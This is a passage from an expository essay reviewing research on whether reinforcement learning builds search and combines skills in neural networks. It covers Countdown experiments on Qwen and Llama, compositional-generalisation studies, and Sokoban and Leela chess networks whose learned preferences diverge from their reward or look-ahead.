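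*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a transformer that explores a tree of possibilities by acting and observing the results, rather than receiving the whole tree in advance. The paper proves that reinforcement learning can produce search in this setting without examples of when to branch or turn back. The proof covers only the transformers and trees it assumes, so it doesn't explain away the earlier failures, but it makes it harder to treat those failures as a general limit on what small training steps can build.

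### Search written out in words

A language model can also search in writing, recording the options and their results in its own text. Its weights still have to perform some steps, such as detecting that a result is wrong. But a model that searches well in writing may have no internal plans like the Sokoban network's.

Current AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This behaviour is clearly goal-directed, but it doesn't show what mechanism produces it. Search written out in text, search inside the weights and a large stock of learned rules could all contribute.

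Written search is easier to study because researchers can read it and control what a model has seen before. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two language models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the problems and Llama about 30 per cent.

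Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to habits that Qwen already had before this training. It checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set itself intermediate targets and worked backwards from the answer much more often than Llama did. To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers gave Llama different kinds of preparation and then the same reinforcement learning:

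| Llama's preparation | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30 per cent |
| Countdown examples that show the habits | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| Examples that show the habits but reach wrong answers | As good as with correct examples |
| Examples with empty or filler reasoning | About 30 to 35 per cent |
| Mathematical text rich in the habits | Comparable to Qwen |
| Mathematical text with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

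Llama couldn't have learned correct solutions from the examples with wrong answers, so it must have benefited from the checking and backtracking in them. The filler examples rule out the simpler explanation that Llama only needed to write more.

This is a good case of co-option. Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict text, some of it written by people who check their work and change their minds. Imitating these habits improves the model's predictions even if it never uses them to solve anything. Reinforcement learning then rewards the same habits for a different reason, because they lead to right answers, and it favors some of them over others. When Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama all four habits, checking and backtracking became more common during training, while the other two declined.

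But the habits were already parts of search before the model acquired them. People had developed them, and the Countdown examples came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable language model. Llama was therefore more like a bacterium that receives a set of useful genes from another species than one that evolves them itself. The experiment shows that a model can learn the parts of a search from text, but not whether training could have produced them without examples to imitate.

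### New combinations or old ones

Reinforcement learning might only make a model use its existing abilities more often. Researchers test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If training raises its success rate on each try to 50 per cent, its chance of success over 256 tries only rises from 92 to nearly 100 per cent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports roughly this pattern across several families of models. The original models could already produce the successful lines of reasoning, and they could also solve some problems that the trained models no longer could.

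Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a similar conclusion by controlling which strategies a model had seen. They taught a small model arithmetic with disguised numbers. In some problems it had to calculate a result, and in others recover an unknown starting number. On harder problems, models that had learned only to work forwards got stuck at about 60 per cent, and those that had learned only to work backwards at about 50 per cent. A model that had learned both strategies came to use each where it worked best, and reached at least 95 per cent. Reinforcement learning also improved the existing strategies, but no new one appeared.

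Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that training can also teach a model new ways to combine skills it already has. They taught a model to apply single functions to strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying one function to the result of another. The model learned combinations it had not seen, including chains longer than those in its training. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Training the model to predict the text of the same examples had none of these effects. In a blog version, Yuan and colleagues argue that tests allowing many attempts show no new skills mainly because they use tasks the original model can already do fairly well.

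They also found that rewarding only the single skills didn't teach the model to combine them. Studies of more realistic tasks have found the same. In *OMEGA* (2025), which tests mathematical reasoning, models often scored above 69 per cent on separate skills after reinforcement learning, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that combined two skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar gap for tasks with data structures such as lists and trees.

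Training on combinations works much better. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes models trained on pairs of linked problems and tested on chains of three. The smallest model, with 4 billion weights, scored 69 per cent, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary training, and the largest, with 30 billion, scored 78 per cent instead of 58. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that models solving Countdown problems reused parts of calculations in arrangements they had not met in training. The models mastered shallow, balanced calculations before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the lopsided ones.

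Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers an explanation that fits most of these results. Reinforcement learning needs the model to produce a complete solution occasionally, so that there is something to reward. In the method Qu used, training compares the reward r for each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem:

advantage of an attempt = r − average r,

apart from a rescaling. If every attempt fails, every r is 0 and so is every advantage. The reward then gives training no direction in which to change the weights, however well the model has mastered the separate skills.

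Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. All three small models in the table could perform each operation almost perfectly. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both, and only a fully correct solution earned a reward. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded before and after reinforcement learning.

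| Model | Separate skills only | With 100 combined examples | With 300 combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 6 → 45 | 75 → 99 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 → 48 | 55 → 98 | 96 → 99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 → 0 | 5 → 31 | 19 → 87 |

The two Qwen models in the first column resemble the digital organisms that earned a reward only for EQU. They had useful parts, but nothing rewarded a step towards combining them. Gemma, however, started with a few rare successes, which were apparently enough for training to build on. It had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once.

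*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of four string functions. Models trained directly with reinforcement learning stayed below 3 per cent. Models that first practised on combinations reached 40 to 48 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised this to between 50 and 61 per cent with half as much training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also identifies the lack of any correct attempt as the obstacle to solving new problems, and proposes training in a planned order to overcome it.

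Qu's experiment also showed that a part can develop inside a larger system without first becoming a working skill on its own, which fits badly with the idea of assembling finished parts. Qu never trained some models on the addition operation alone, but included it in 300 combined examples. These models almost always failed when tested on the operation alone, yet they sometimes used it correctly within a complete solution. Reinforcement learning raised their success on the combined problems from less than 1 per cent to between 17 and 40 per cent.

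These experiments support the unreachability argument's claim that useful parts don't come together merely because the combination would be valuable. They also show that the missing step can be small. A few hundred examples, or a handful of accidental successes, let training combine parts that it had seemed unable to combine. Most of the models were small and most of the tasks artificial, so these numbers may not hold for larger systems.

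### A search and its goal

A search procedure can serve many goals, and training may shape the procedure and the goal differently. In Sokoban, training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every move, which favours short solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to its target sooner, not because the values in its route channels measure length. They used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes. The network's standard for choosing routes therefore differs from the reward, although the two usually lead to the same moves.

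In chess, a network's learned preferences can override the result of looking ahead. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of the chess network Leela had found the winning move, but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead worked normally in these positions. About 87 per cent of the solutions involved giving up a piece, and Leela usually replaced the winning move with a quieter one. When the researchers adjusted Leela's internal numbers to weaken its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. Finding search inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

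These results are much weaker evidence about whether training can give a network a particular lasting goal. Every Sokoban level displays its targets on the board, and every chess game ends in a win or a draw, so neither network needs a goal that extends beyond the current game. The language models likewise received a new problem each time, and their reward depended only on that problem. None of these experiments tested the change of time horizon that Carlsmith considers.
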